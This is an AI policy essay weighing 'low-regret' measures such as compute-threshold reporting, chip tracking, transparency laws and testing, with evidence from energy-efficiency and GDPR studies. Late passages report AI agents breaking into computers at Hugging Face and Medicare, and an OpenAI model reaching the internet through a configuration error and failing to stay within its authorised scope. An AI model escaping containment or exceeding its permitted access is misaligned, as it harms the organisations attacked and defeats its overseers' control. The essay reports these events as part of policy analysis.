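Critics think the checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers might exploit the location software. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill can't be read as requiring a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that might hinder the chip. That limits what the government can demand, but attackers could still look for weaknesses in whatever software companies add.

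### How a threshold wears out

Compute monitoring rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities require very large amounts of compute, which only a few companies can afford. Training costs support this. The Centre for Future Generations reports that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

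But this is what it takes to reach a new level of ability first. Matching that level later takes less compute, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of k each year, a developer who waits n years needs 10^26/k^n operations to match a run of 10^26. A threefold fall each year is close to common estimates for language models, while a sixfold fall would be unusually fast.

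| Year | Compute needed if it falls 3 times a year | Compute needed if it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By 2026, the computing power needed for the same ability is well below both the American and European thresholds. Customers whom the new export rule would miss could also obtain that much computing power. At a third of their top speed, 750 H100 chips would take about six months to complete 3.7 × 10^24 operations and about three weeks to complete 4.6 × 10^23. A company could stay under the limit by renting slightly fewer chips and finish only a little later.

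The threshold would become outdated even faster if AI sped up research. If training methods everywhere improved at twice their old pace, the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, the yearly factor of 3 would be squared to 9. After three years, a developer would need only 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. A threshold based only on training compute does not count the compute this uses. BIS's threshold for clusters would have covered some of it, since it depended on cluster size, but copies of a model can run in separate, smaller data centres.

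In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 5 × 10^24. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but only the large one is above the American threshold. If a different company trained the small model, it would not have to report anything.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can download the model and adapt it with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the developer can't recall the copies. Open models also spread widely in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, so a compute threshold could fail even if AI progress slowed.

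The Chinese start-up DeepSeek gave an early warning of these problems. Winter and Bullock recall that SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so DeepSeek spent more in total, but the gap is still very large.

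A fixed threshold also covers too many models as time passes. Analysts expect 200 or more models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and most of them will probably be unremarkable by then. Regulators would be reading reports about ordinary models while models below the threshold gained abilities that had once seemed dangerous.

### The source of progress matters more than the date

If AI improves mainly because a few companies train ever larger models, reports of training runs are useful whether transformative AI is near or far. Reporting is also the only measure in the low-regret package that could let a government learn about a model before it exists. If an official learned in April that a developer planned a training run ten times larger than any before, testers and security clearances could be ready by October.

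In the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, however, companies also use a great deal of compute to run experiments and to operate AI systems that do research. No single training run has to be unusually large. Newsom's panel proposed that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would suit this scenario better.

If progress comes mainly from methods that need less computing power, officials will learn less from reports of large training runs and may be falsely reassured by them. This could happen as easily in a fast scenario as in a slow one. A government that relied on compute thresholds would be in the most danger if progress were rapid and training needed little computing power, because developers it wasn't watching would quickly gain new abilities.

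In the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the main risks come from how hospitals, banks and criminals use AI. The government would learn almost nothing about these uses from compute reports, but the reporting rule would waste only about $1 million of companies' time a year and the salaries of a few officials.

Control of access could do much more harm in that world, and American policy shows how monitoring can turn into control. In January 2025, just over a year after Biden's order used a compute threshold to decide who should report, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Foster now plans a bill that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced chips, and each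 chip to verify its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act's ban on kill switches wouldn't stop a later Congress from passing such a law. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a rival's laboratory or a university's research.

Controls don't always tighten, though. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. It rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, but the same document created licences for remote access. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), a bill that has passed the House would go further and let the Commerce Department license chip rentals themselves.

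### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters can reply that a compute threshold only determines which developers are questioned. Under BIS's proposal, the 10^26 threshold triggered an email, and questions about dangerous abilities came afterwards. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer loses a few hundred hours.

Officials can also update the compute threshold. Winter and Bullock agree that a simple threshold written into law will soon become obsolete, so they want legislators to let an agency define which models the law covers and revise the definition regularly. They accept that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislators do. They also think SB 1047 had a fixed cost threshold partly to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them.

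Updating the reporting threshold is difficult because regulators have reasons both to lower it and to raise it. To keep covering models with the abilities of a 10^26 run from 2023, they would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^24 by 2027, even if the compute needed for those abilities fell only threefold each year. Many more developers would then have to report, not just five or so rich companies. To keep the list that short, regulators would have to raise the threshold, and more models with known dangerous abilities would fall below it.

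Whether to raise or lower the reporting threshold depends on what the government fears. A government worried about abilities that nobody has seen before should raise it and follow the largest runs. If the worry is a known ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold can only give officials time to prepare. An ability that first appears in a run of 10^27 operations will need less than 10^26 after about two years if the compute required falls threefold each year, after about 15 months if it falls sixfold, and after about a year if it falls ninefold. Officials could use that time, which is shortest in the scenario with the fastest progress, to arrange for companies to repair vulnerable software or for laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material.

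A filter also does nothing about dangerous models it misses. The European Commission can designate smaller models, which partly solves this problem, but only if someone notices those models.

### A cheap bet and two more expensive ones

The reporting rule is a low-regret measure because, if it proves useless, it will have wasted only about 5,000 hours of company time and a few salaries. But its benefit depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in very large models from a few companies. That assumption has been reasonable so far. The hacking skills that alarmed Western governments in 2026 appeared in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that BIS would almost certainly have been questioning if the rule had survived.

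Customer checks and chip tracking are harder to defend as policies that make sense under every forecast. Supporters want them mainly to keep advanced chips from China, so someone who expects slow progress, or thinks export controls do more harm than good, would see little benefit in them. They would be much more valuable if governments agreed to limit AI development and needed to check that nobody was cheating. Chips stay in use for years, so a government that waited for such an agreement before requiring tracking would start with a large stock of chips it couldn't locate. This is a good reason to develop the technology early, but it depends on one scenario, and the power to switch chips off would be dangerous in most of the others.

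## Costs that the no-regret label leaves out

Estimates that make a rule's burden look small, such as a few thousand hours of company time a year for a reporting rule, usually cover one rule on its own in its first years. Other costs arise only when a government adopts several measures together or when a rule outlasts the conditions that prompted it, and supporters of the low-regret package seldom estimate these. The history of energy saving, the original no-regret policy, shows that even the estimates they do make need checking.

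### What happened when economists measured home insulation

Since 1976 the US Weatherization Assistance Program has paid for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in more than 7 million low-income homes. It pays only for work that should save more than it costs according to an engineering model, so every job is no-regret by that estimate.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, checked the model against energy bills. From about 30,000 Michigan households that seemed to qualify, they chose about a quarter at random and encouraged them to apply, with nearly 7,000 visits, more than 32,000 phone calls and help with the forms. The other households could still apply on their own. Under 1% of them took part, compared with about 6% of the encouraged households. Because the economists had assigned the encouragement at random, they could attribute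 any difference in energy use between the groups to the extra homes that took part because of the campaign.

Those homes used 10 to 20% less energy and saved about $232 a year, far below the $653 the model had predicted. The work cost $4,585 on average, so it would take nearly 20 years to pay for itself instead of the predicted seven, but the improvements last only about 16 years. A household that had paid for the work itself would have earned a return of −2.3% a year. When the economists added the benefits of lower pollution, and valued the saved energy at what it cost to supply instead of its retail price, the return was −7.8%. The programme failed this test even though it was more generous than the IPCC's, which doesn't count climate benefits. Indoor temperatures rose by perhaps 0.65°F, too little for families keeping their homes warmer to explain the gap between predicted and actual savings.

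NASCSP, an association of the state agencies that deliver such services, defended the programme and objected to an earlier version of the study. It pointed out that the researchers had studied two local providers in one state and matched audit records for only 1,638 homes. It added that some families had no working furnace beforehand, so their bills rose for a good reason. These are fair reasons not to apply the result everywhere, though Michigan's cold winters should have made insulation pay better there than in most places.

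NASCSP also complained that the economists had ignored comfort, safety and health. NRDC's *Federal Weatherization Assistance Program Provides Benefits Four Times Its Costs* puts the combined benefits at more than $13,000 per household, citing a national evaluation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Weatherization Works* (Tonn, Carroll and colleagues, 2014) summarised that evaluation, which the Department of Energy had commissioned to assess its own programme. Fowlie and colleagues found that nearly $5,000 of the claimed benefit came from avoided deaths, which the evaluators had inferred from a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The evaluators had not tested whether the effect was statistically significant, and they had left out the harm to health from higher radon and formaldehyde levels in sealed homes. Even without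 the avoided deaths, about $8,000 of claimed benefit remains, so the programme's total value is still disputed. But lower bills did not cover the cost in Michigan, despite the promise that they would.

Later work in Illinois helps explain why. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, attributed up to 41% of the shortfall to errors in the engineering model, especially for wall insulation, and 43% to differences in workmanship. Warmer homes accounted for only 6%.

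AI policy has no equivalent of the Michigan study. If, under slow progress, the hypothetical testing laboratory fell as far short of its forecast savings as the insulation did, it would save about £28 million instead of £80 million, and its loss would grow from £20 million to about £72 million. That would still be small beside the £5 billion at stake under fast progress, so the laboratory might remain a low-regret measure. The Illinois result also suggests that a country that estimates the value of a testing body from AISI's record, then staffs its own with junior recruits, should expect less than its estimate.

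### What companies and governments pay

Official cost estimates for AI rules mostly cover governments' own spending. The California Senate's final analysis of SB 53, available on GovBuddy, estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards for eight positions. It did not estimate developers' costs.

The $2 million estimate was also made for an earlier version of the bill. It appears in an August 2025 analysis, also on GovBuddy. At that point, the bill would have had the Attorney General review incident reports and summaries of compulsory audits. Legislators then gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits, but the estimate stayed the same. The true cost could be higher or lower, though it is still modest. By comparison, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026)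 expected a proposed ballot measure creating a new AI commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from fees and penalties. It also warned that companies might change their research or investment plans in response.

SB 53's sponsors argued that its demands were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, and that it would not burden smaller companies at all. The first claim is plausible for a company such as OpenAI, which published a lot before the law. The second is not quite true of the final law, because a developer with little revenue still has to publish a report and disclose incidents if it trains a model above the compute threshold.

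MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York requires large developers to file statements, renew them every two years and each pay a share of the new office's budget. But Morrison Foerster found that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. For a company that already complies in California, New York's law mainly adds the fee, the filing and a faster incident report.

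The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate covers a European Parliament draft that never became law in that form. Still, the percentages show why a fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller developers, since a $1 million compliance bill is 1% of a $100 million project but 0.1% of a $1 billion one.

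Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that business groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours a year for the compute reporting rule was far too low. The head of one payments company guessed that the rule would cost each company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even if all 15 companies in the department's upper estimate had paid the higher sum, the total would have been about $12 million a year.

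Rinehart's broader complaint about official figures has better support. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors ran in both directions, they show that the estimates are unreliable but not that they are generally too low. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer. For the compute rule, their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company, against an official figure of 333. He concluded that officials underestimate costs, but one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure, and none of the estimates was based on a company's actual experience of complying with the rule.

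His other example is more useful because it shows how quickly costs rise with the number of companies covered. California's economists estimated that new state privacy rules, which include cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and notices about automated decisions, would cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year. That is an average of about $65,000 for each of the 52,326 businesses that come under the state's privacy law. At the same average, a rule for five AI developers would cost about $330,000 in total. Extending a transparency rule from the makers of AI models to every company that uses one would raise its cost far more than doubling the length of the required report.

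### What the GDPR did to small companies

The closest measured evidence of how such rules affect a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

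The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that people would get about a third less value from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also removes some that would have become popular.

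Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the GDPR cut the profits of exposed firms by about 8% on average. The estimated fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones were barely affected.

SB 53's direct effects are very different from the GDPR's. The GDPR applied even to a student who wrote an app at home, while SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Those duties fall on the leading companies and spare most of their challengers, which if anything helps the challengers slightly. A company with $490 million in revenue would be very unlikely to give up growth to stay below the threshold, because it would save only the salaries of a few compliance staff.

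The GDPR is a closer guide to indirect effects. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because using them brought legal risk. A hospital might similarly avoid a small AI company if large developers could show it an auditor's report and the small one couldn't. Reporting duties for all the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI would also be much more like the GDPR. The EU's AI Act already regulates many of these uses, so the GDPR studies are better evidence about that part of the Act than about its rules for the largest models.

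### Rules that last and rules that grow

A rule's cost also depends on how long it stays in force after it stops being useful. Legislators have to define a powerful model when they know little about future models, and compute thresholds can become outdated by covering too many models or too few. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the legislature has to enact any change the review recommends. The bill's August 2025 version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed this power, which kept the definition under their control but made the law slower to correct.

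Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual reviews will come too late to guide decisions. In the slow scenario, the danger is instead that nobody repeals a pointless duty. Winter and Bullock concede that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They use this to argue against strict rules, but it also applies to their own reporting rules. The US law on home taping that they cite as a failure has still not been repealed after more than three decades.

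Light rules can also expand. New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState, and its budget comes from fees on the developers it supervises. The fees protect the office from the funding shortage that has held back the American testing centre. But because taxpayers don't pay for the office, they have less reason to complain if it becomes too large.

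So far, however, AI rules have shrunk at least as often as they have grown. New York cut its fines and removed an audit requirement before its law was final. California dropped compulsory audits, the Commerce Department abandoned its reporting rule, and the federal government rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule without ever enforcing it. But Illinois added audits to California's model, and a state panel recommended compulsory testing within 14 months of SB 53's adoption. Most of the cuts came before the rules took effect, when companies have the most influence over them. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether such a law becomes harder to cut back.

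A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would limit the loss in the slow scenario. In the middling scenario, however, a distracted legislature might let a useful law lapse.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

Another drawback of American transparency rules is that states passed them while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that California's and New York's laws could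 be prime targets. By April 2026 the administration had also called for pre-empting state laws that regulate AI development.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one. As of December 2026, all three state laws still stand, though New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. Companies therefore have to prepare for rules that may disappear, and states may have to pay lawyers to defend them. The estimates for SB 53 include neither expense.

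Industry groups see the main cost in having to follow many different laws. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, predicted in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that a patchwork of state rules would become "an untenable compliance nightmare". It was objecting to an early version of New York's bill, before the state brought it into line with California's. Once the frameworks are identical, much of this objection disappears, though it would return if other states wrote their own definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the main regimes have converged on tools such as incident reporting but differ over whom to cover. Congress would have to settle that question before it could replace them with a single standard.

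Pre-emption could harm the public more than the patchwork of state laws burdens companies. If Congress adopted a national standard as strong as California's, companies would save some duplicated work and the public would lose little. If it banned state laws and put nothing in their place, the published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections could all disappear at once. Congress could also copy a light state law and forbid states to add anything stronger, so that a first step became the upper limit. This outcome would suit the industry best. Bullock (2026) opposes "premature and overbroad preemption" for a similar reason, because his strategy depends on governments keeping their options open. A supporter who calls a state transparency law low-regret should count this outcome among the possible losses, even though Congress would be responsible for it.

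### False reassurance

People who can't judge an AI model for themselves may take a published safety report as proof that the model is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that evaluations "may be interpreted (potentially undesirably) as safety assurances". SB 53's sponsors quoted that sentence in their letter of support to argue for publishing more about the tests.

Publication doesn't always correct the mistake. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who had seen the jar more closely gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Telling the estimators about this conflict of interest made their results worse. They discounted the advice too little, while the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to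 mislead someone who had been warned. The stakes were small, and SB 53 punishes false statements, which the experimenters did not. But the result is evidence against assuming that readers who are told the truth about a source will judge it correctly.

Audits can mislead experts as well as the public. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. When journalists reported suspicions of fraud in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of the journalists. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing. Years of approved accounts had made the critics easier to dismiss, though the audits weren't the regulator's only reason for trusting Wirecard.

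For AI, officials' mistakes matter more than the public's. The case for starting with a light package assumes that the government will tighten the rules if AI advances quickly. An official who has seen many satisfactory audits may be slower to tighten them, and in the earlier invented example, that delay would raise the damage from 45 units to the full 80. The risk is greatest with audits like those Illinois will require, because a developer that promises little can easily pass one.

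Defenders of the reports can reply that having less information is no safer. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promises only because they were public. OpenAI had published them voluntarily before SB 53, but the law now requires large developers to publish such promises and keep them. This is a good argument against abolishing the reports, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the word "compliant". Auditors could help by stating, next to the verdict, which dangers they did not examine and how little the framework required.

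Nobody seems to have measured false reassurance from AI reports, although it would be easy. A researcher could give officials a real model report, ask how likely they think a serious incident is, and compare their answers with those of officials who had read only a list of the tests.

### Time, staff and goodwill

Of the resources a policy uses, public money is the easiest to replace. Legislators can pass only so many bills in a session, few people can read an AI evaluation critically, and a government that wants to attract an industry can oppose it only so often.

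SB 1047 took up most of California's 2024 session and ended in a veto. The state needed another year to pass a narrower law, and its Department of Justice told legislators that it couldn't take on the new work without more money. The shortage of specialists is harder to solve than the shortage of money. A Californian office that reads incident reports, New York's new regulator, the auditors that Illinois will require and Europe's AI Office all need people with similar skills, and AISI and the AI companies are competing for them too. Each measure can look affordable on its own, but together they might leave every office with too few experts.

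Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited effort and political capital, but governments have a limited supply of both. A minister who spends a year on a disclosure bill can't spend the same year on the security of AI laboratories. The industry raises a similar complaint about its own staff. In a joint letter that the R Street Institute (2025) published, business groups warned that New York's bill might divert resources from research to compliance. A related coalition argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that checklists could leave consumers less protected if they kept engineers from safety work. That would be a serious loss if a company gave the paperwork to its safety researchers, but most of it suits lawyers better.

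Light measures may also reduce public support for heavier ones. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found this in six experiments on climate policy, including one with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when they also offered a painless alternative, enrolling households in a green electricity plan by default and letting them opt out. The researchers suggested that the easy option gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the easy option would achieve, and played down the economic cost of the tax, support for the tax no longer fell, and people still supported the easy option.

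These were answers to survey questions, and a legislature under pressure from lobbyists may behave differently. But they are the best evidence available for the concern that light AI rules displace stronger ones. They suggest that a minister who introduces a transparency law can take the simple precaution of saying plainly how much danger the law does not address.

### Two opposite complaints about light rules

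Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries about the reverse problem. He argues for "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock summarise as enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards. On this view, regulation does the greatest harm by preventing products from being built, a loss that no budget office records. Winter and Bullock themselves give critics of regulation a good example. Strict rules arguably made nuclear power too expensive in many places, and Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

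They answer that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did, some regulation is unavoidable, and they suggest that people who want none are tacitly assuming that AI won't become so powerful. This reply works well in the fast scenario but is weak in the slow one, where the critics' argument is strongest. But a duty to publish a safety framework is far less demanding than a reactor licence, so to show that the light package is costly, the critics need evidence that it leads to licensing.

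Those who fear that a transparency law will displace stronger rules need evidence that it prevents licensing. One law can't prevent licensing and lead to it at the same time, but it might stall stronger rules in quiet years and lead to them after a disaster. California's record fits this pattern, since much stricter proposals followed its light law only after the attack on Hugging Face. Thierer could cite the quick return of a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. His opponents could reply that the requirement was still only a recommendation in December 2026. One state's experience can't show which side is right.

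### What would have to be measured

To call a measure low-regret is to make a claim about the size of its loss, so the evidence has to show that the loss is small. For a transparency rule like California's, a government could write down, before the rule takes effect, the largest annual loss it would accept and the alternative it is comparing the rule with. It would then need to record:

- **Extra work:** the hours that developers spend beyond what they already did voluntarily, taken from time sheets, with separate figures for the smallest company covered.
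- **Lost products:** models that developers delay or withhold because of the rule, and companies that stop just short of a threshold.
- **Use:** who read the published documents, and which purchases, investigations or rules changed as a result.
- **Beliefs:** whether officials and buyers come away more confident than the tests justify.
- **Diverted staff:** which other work the government's specialists put off in order to read the reports.
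- **Growth:** a new cost estimate each time officials extend the rule, and a date on which it lapses unless legislators renew it.

New York's later starting date won't provide a clean comparison with California, because the same few developers operate in both states. The Michigan study offers a better method for some of the other measures. A government could randomly choose half of its public hospitals, offer them a testing laboratory's help whenever they buy AI software, and count the failed purchases in both groups two years later. As in Michigan, the researchers would have to account for hospitals that declined. The results would replace a guess like the example's £80 million saving with a measured figure. That saving determines whether a laboratory pays for itself if AI advances slowly.

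No trial can measure the value of these measures in the fast scenario before it happens. A low-regret claim doesn't depend on that value, but a claim that the measures are worthwhile on average does. Some losses under slow progress will also be impossible to measure, especially inventions that nobody attempts. If a rule covers five companies, an analyst can ask each one which projects it dropped and check the answers against its internal plans. That would be impossible with 50,000 companies, which is one more reason to keep a measure narrow until its losses are known.

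A government that expects fast progress can't wait two years for results. It can adopt the rule and collect the evidence afterwards, but only if it asks for the evidence at the outset. SB 53 requires a yearly recommendation on its definitions and a yearly summary of incidents, but it does not require anyone to find out how many hours the reports take or who reads them.

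## Whether the package is enough if transformative AI is near

When Clark published his no-regret list in March 2025, he wrote that it would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. The low-regret package has the same weakness, because most of it helps governments see what is happening and little of it lets them intervene. Sarma and colleagues say something similar about the robust investments they recommend. If the credible forecasters who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right, governments would have to radically compress much of this preparation, or events might overtake it entirely. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason to hurry.

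### The steps Clark thought people might regret

Clark described three stronger steps that make sense if powerful AI is close but would probably look like mistakes if it isn't:

- **Extreme security at AI companies.** Protection strict enough to stop hackers and disloyal employees would make the work miserable and slow it down. Companies might later tire of the rules and abandon them.
- **Compulsory outside testing before release.** This would delay new models and could provoke the kind of opposition that California's SB 1047 met in 2024.
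- **Dramatic public warnings.** Demonstrating a particular misuse of AI might persuade officials to act. If the misuse then failed to appear, they would take later warnings less seriously, and a criminal might copy the demonstration.

Clark worries about lost goodwill at least as much as about money. A government that imposes harsh rules too early may find it harder to impose them again when it needs them. His view that compulsory testing would be "extremely costly" needs an independent check, since Anthropic would bear that cost.

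Events in 2026 made one of these steps less risky. Nobody has to stage a demonstration of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, because agents already did so at Hugging Face and Medicare. An official who warns about hacking can point to those cases and won't look foolish if no further attack comes. There is no similar case to support warnings that people might lose control of AI development altogether, so those warnings still carry the risk that Clark describes.

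### How long laws take

| Law | First draft | Adoption | Main duties begin | Fines or audits begin | From draft to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 52 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, with changes in 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |
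| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 2026 | January 2027, frameworks in 2028 | Audits in 2028 | Up to 36 months for frameworks and audits |

The European law took longest partly because the Commission's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. California had already spent 2024 on SB 1047, so SB 53's own timeline understates how long the state took. Counting from when SB 1047 appeared in February 2024, California needed 23 months to bring a safety law for the largest developers into force.

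Under the fast forecasts, there is little time to pass another law. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is in 2027. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

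| Measure | Middle of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | Britain's institute is at work, the American centre has lost senior staff, and engineers who applied in late 2026 may still lack clearances | Those engineers probably have clearances |
| Public testing | British and American testers examine models that companies agree to share | The same, unless a legislature compels access |
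| Transparency rules | In force in California, New York and the EU | Illinois adds frameworks and audits |
| Incident reporting | In force in California, New York and the EU | Possibly Australia too |
| Compute monitoring | The EU's threshold and the American checks on who rents exported chips | Possibly chip tracking, if Congress requires it |

Some version of every measure would therefore be in operation somewhere by the middle of 2027. The package is patchy, but most of it would arrive in time.

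The outlook is much worse for rules that legislators have yet to pass. A compulsory testing bill introduced in California in December 2026 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53 did. An urgency clause could bring it into force immediately, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

### How far a warning travels

Timely information is useful only if somebody can act on it. METR's work on Anthropic shows how far a warning got in 2026.

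1. **An outsider gets access.** Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview its staff, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No American law required the company to let anyone in.
2. **The outsider finds a problem.** In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size, questions and framing. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.
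3. **Other people check the evidence.** In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.
4. **Somebody compares the finding with a threshold.** Anthropic's own policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, of METR, read the policy and the report and thought the company had already crossed it, Mowshowitz reports. The official judgement belongs to Anthropic.
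5. **Somebody decides what to do.** Only Anthropic could decide to slow its research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company redacted details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't apply to sharing them with a government office that can keep secrets. California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but these need not include what METR saw.

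Governments have some authority at the last step, but little of it fits this case. California can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, but that would hardly affect a model the developer uses only for research in California. A court can order a company to change its conduct, as California has asked one to do in its case against OpenAI. But the state filed that case four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and in a fast scenario four months could be most of the time available.

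The warning therefore reached the public, other companies and probably several ministers. No public office was responsible for deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, or could have ordered it to slow down if it had.

### Why companies paused in 2026

Warnings can lead companies to stop work without legal compulsion, as happened several times that year. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the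 model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Public measures seem to have contributed little to these decisions. The companies found the problems in their own systems, and no regulator ordered them to stop. OpenAI's September pause came before both the voluntary White House accord and California's lawsuit, so neither caused it. The prospect of regulation may still have influenced OpenAI, but outsiders cannot measure that.

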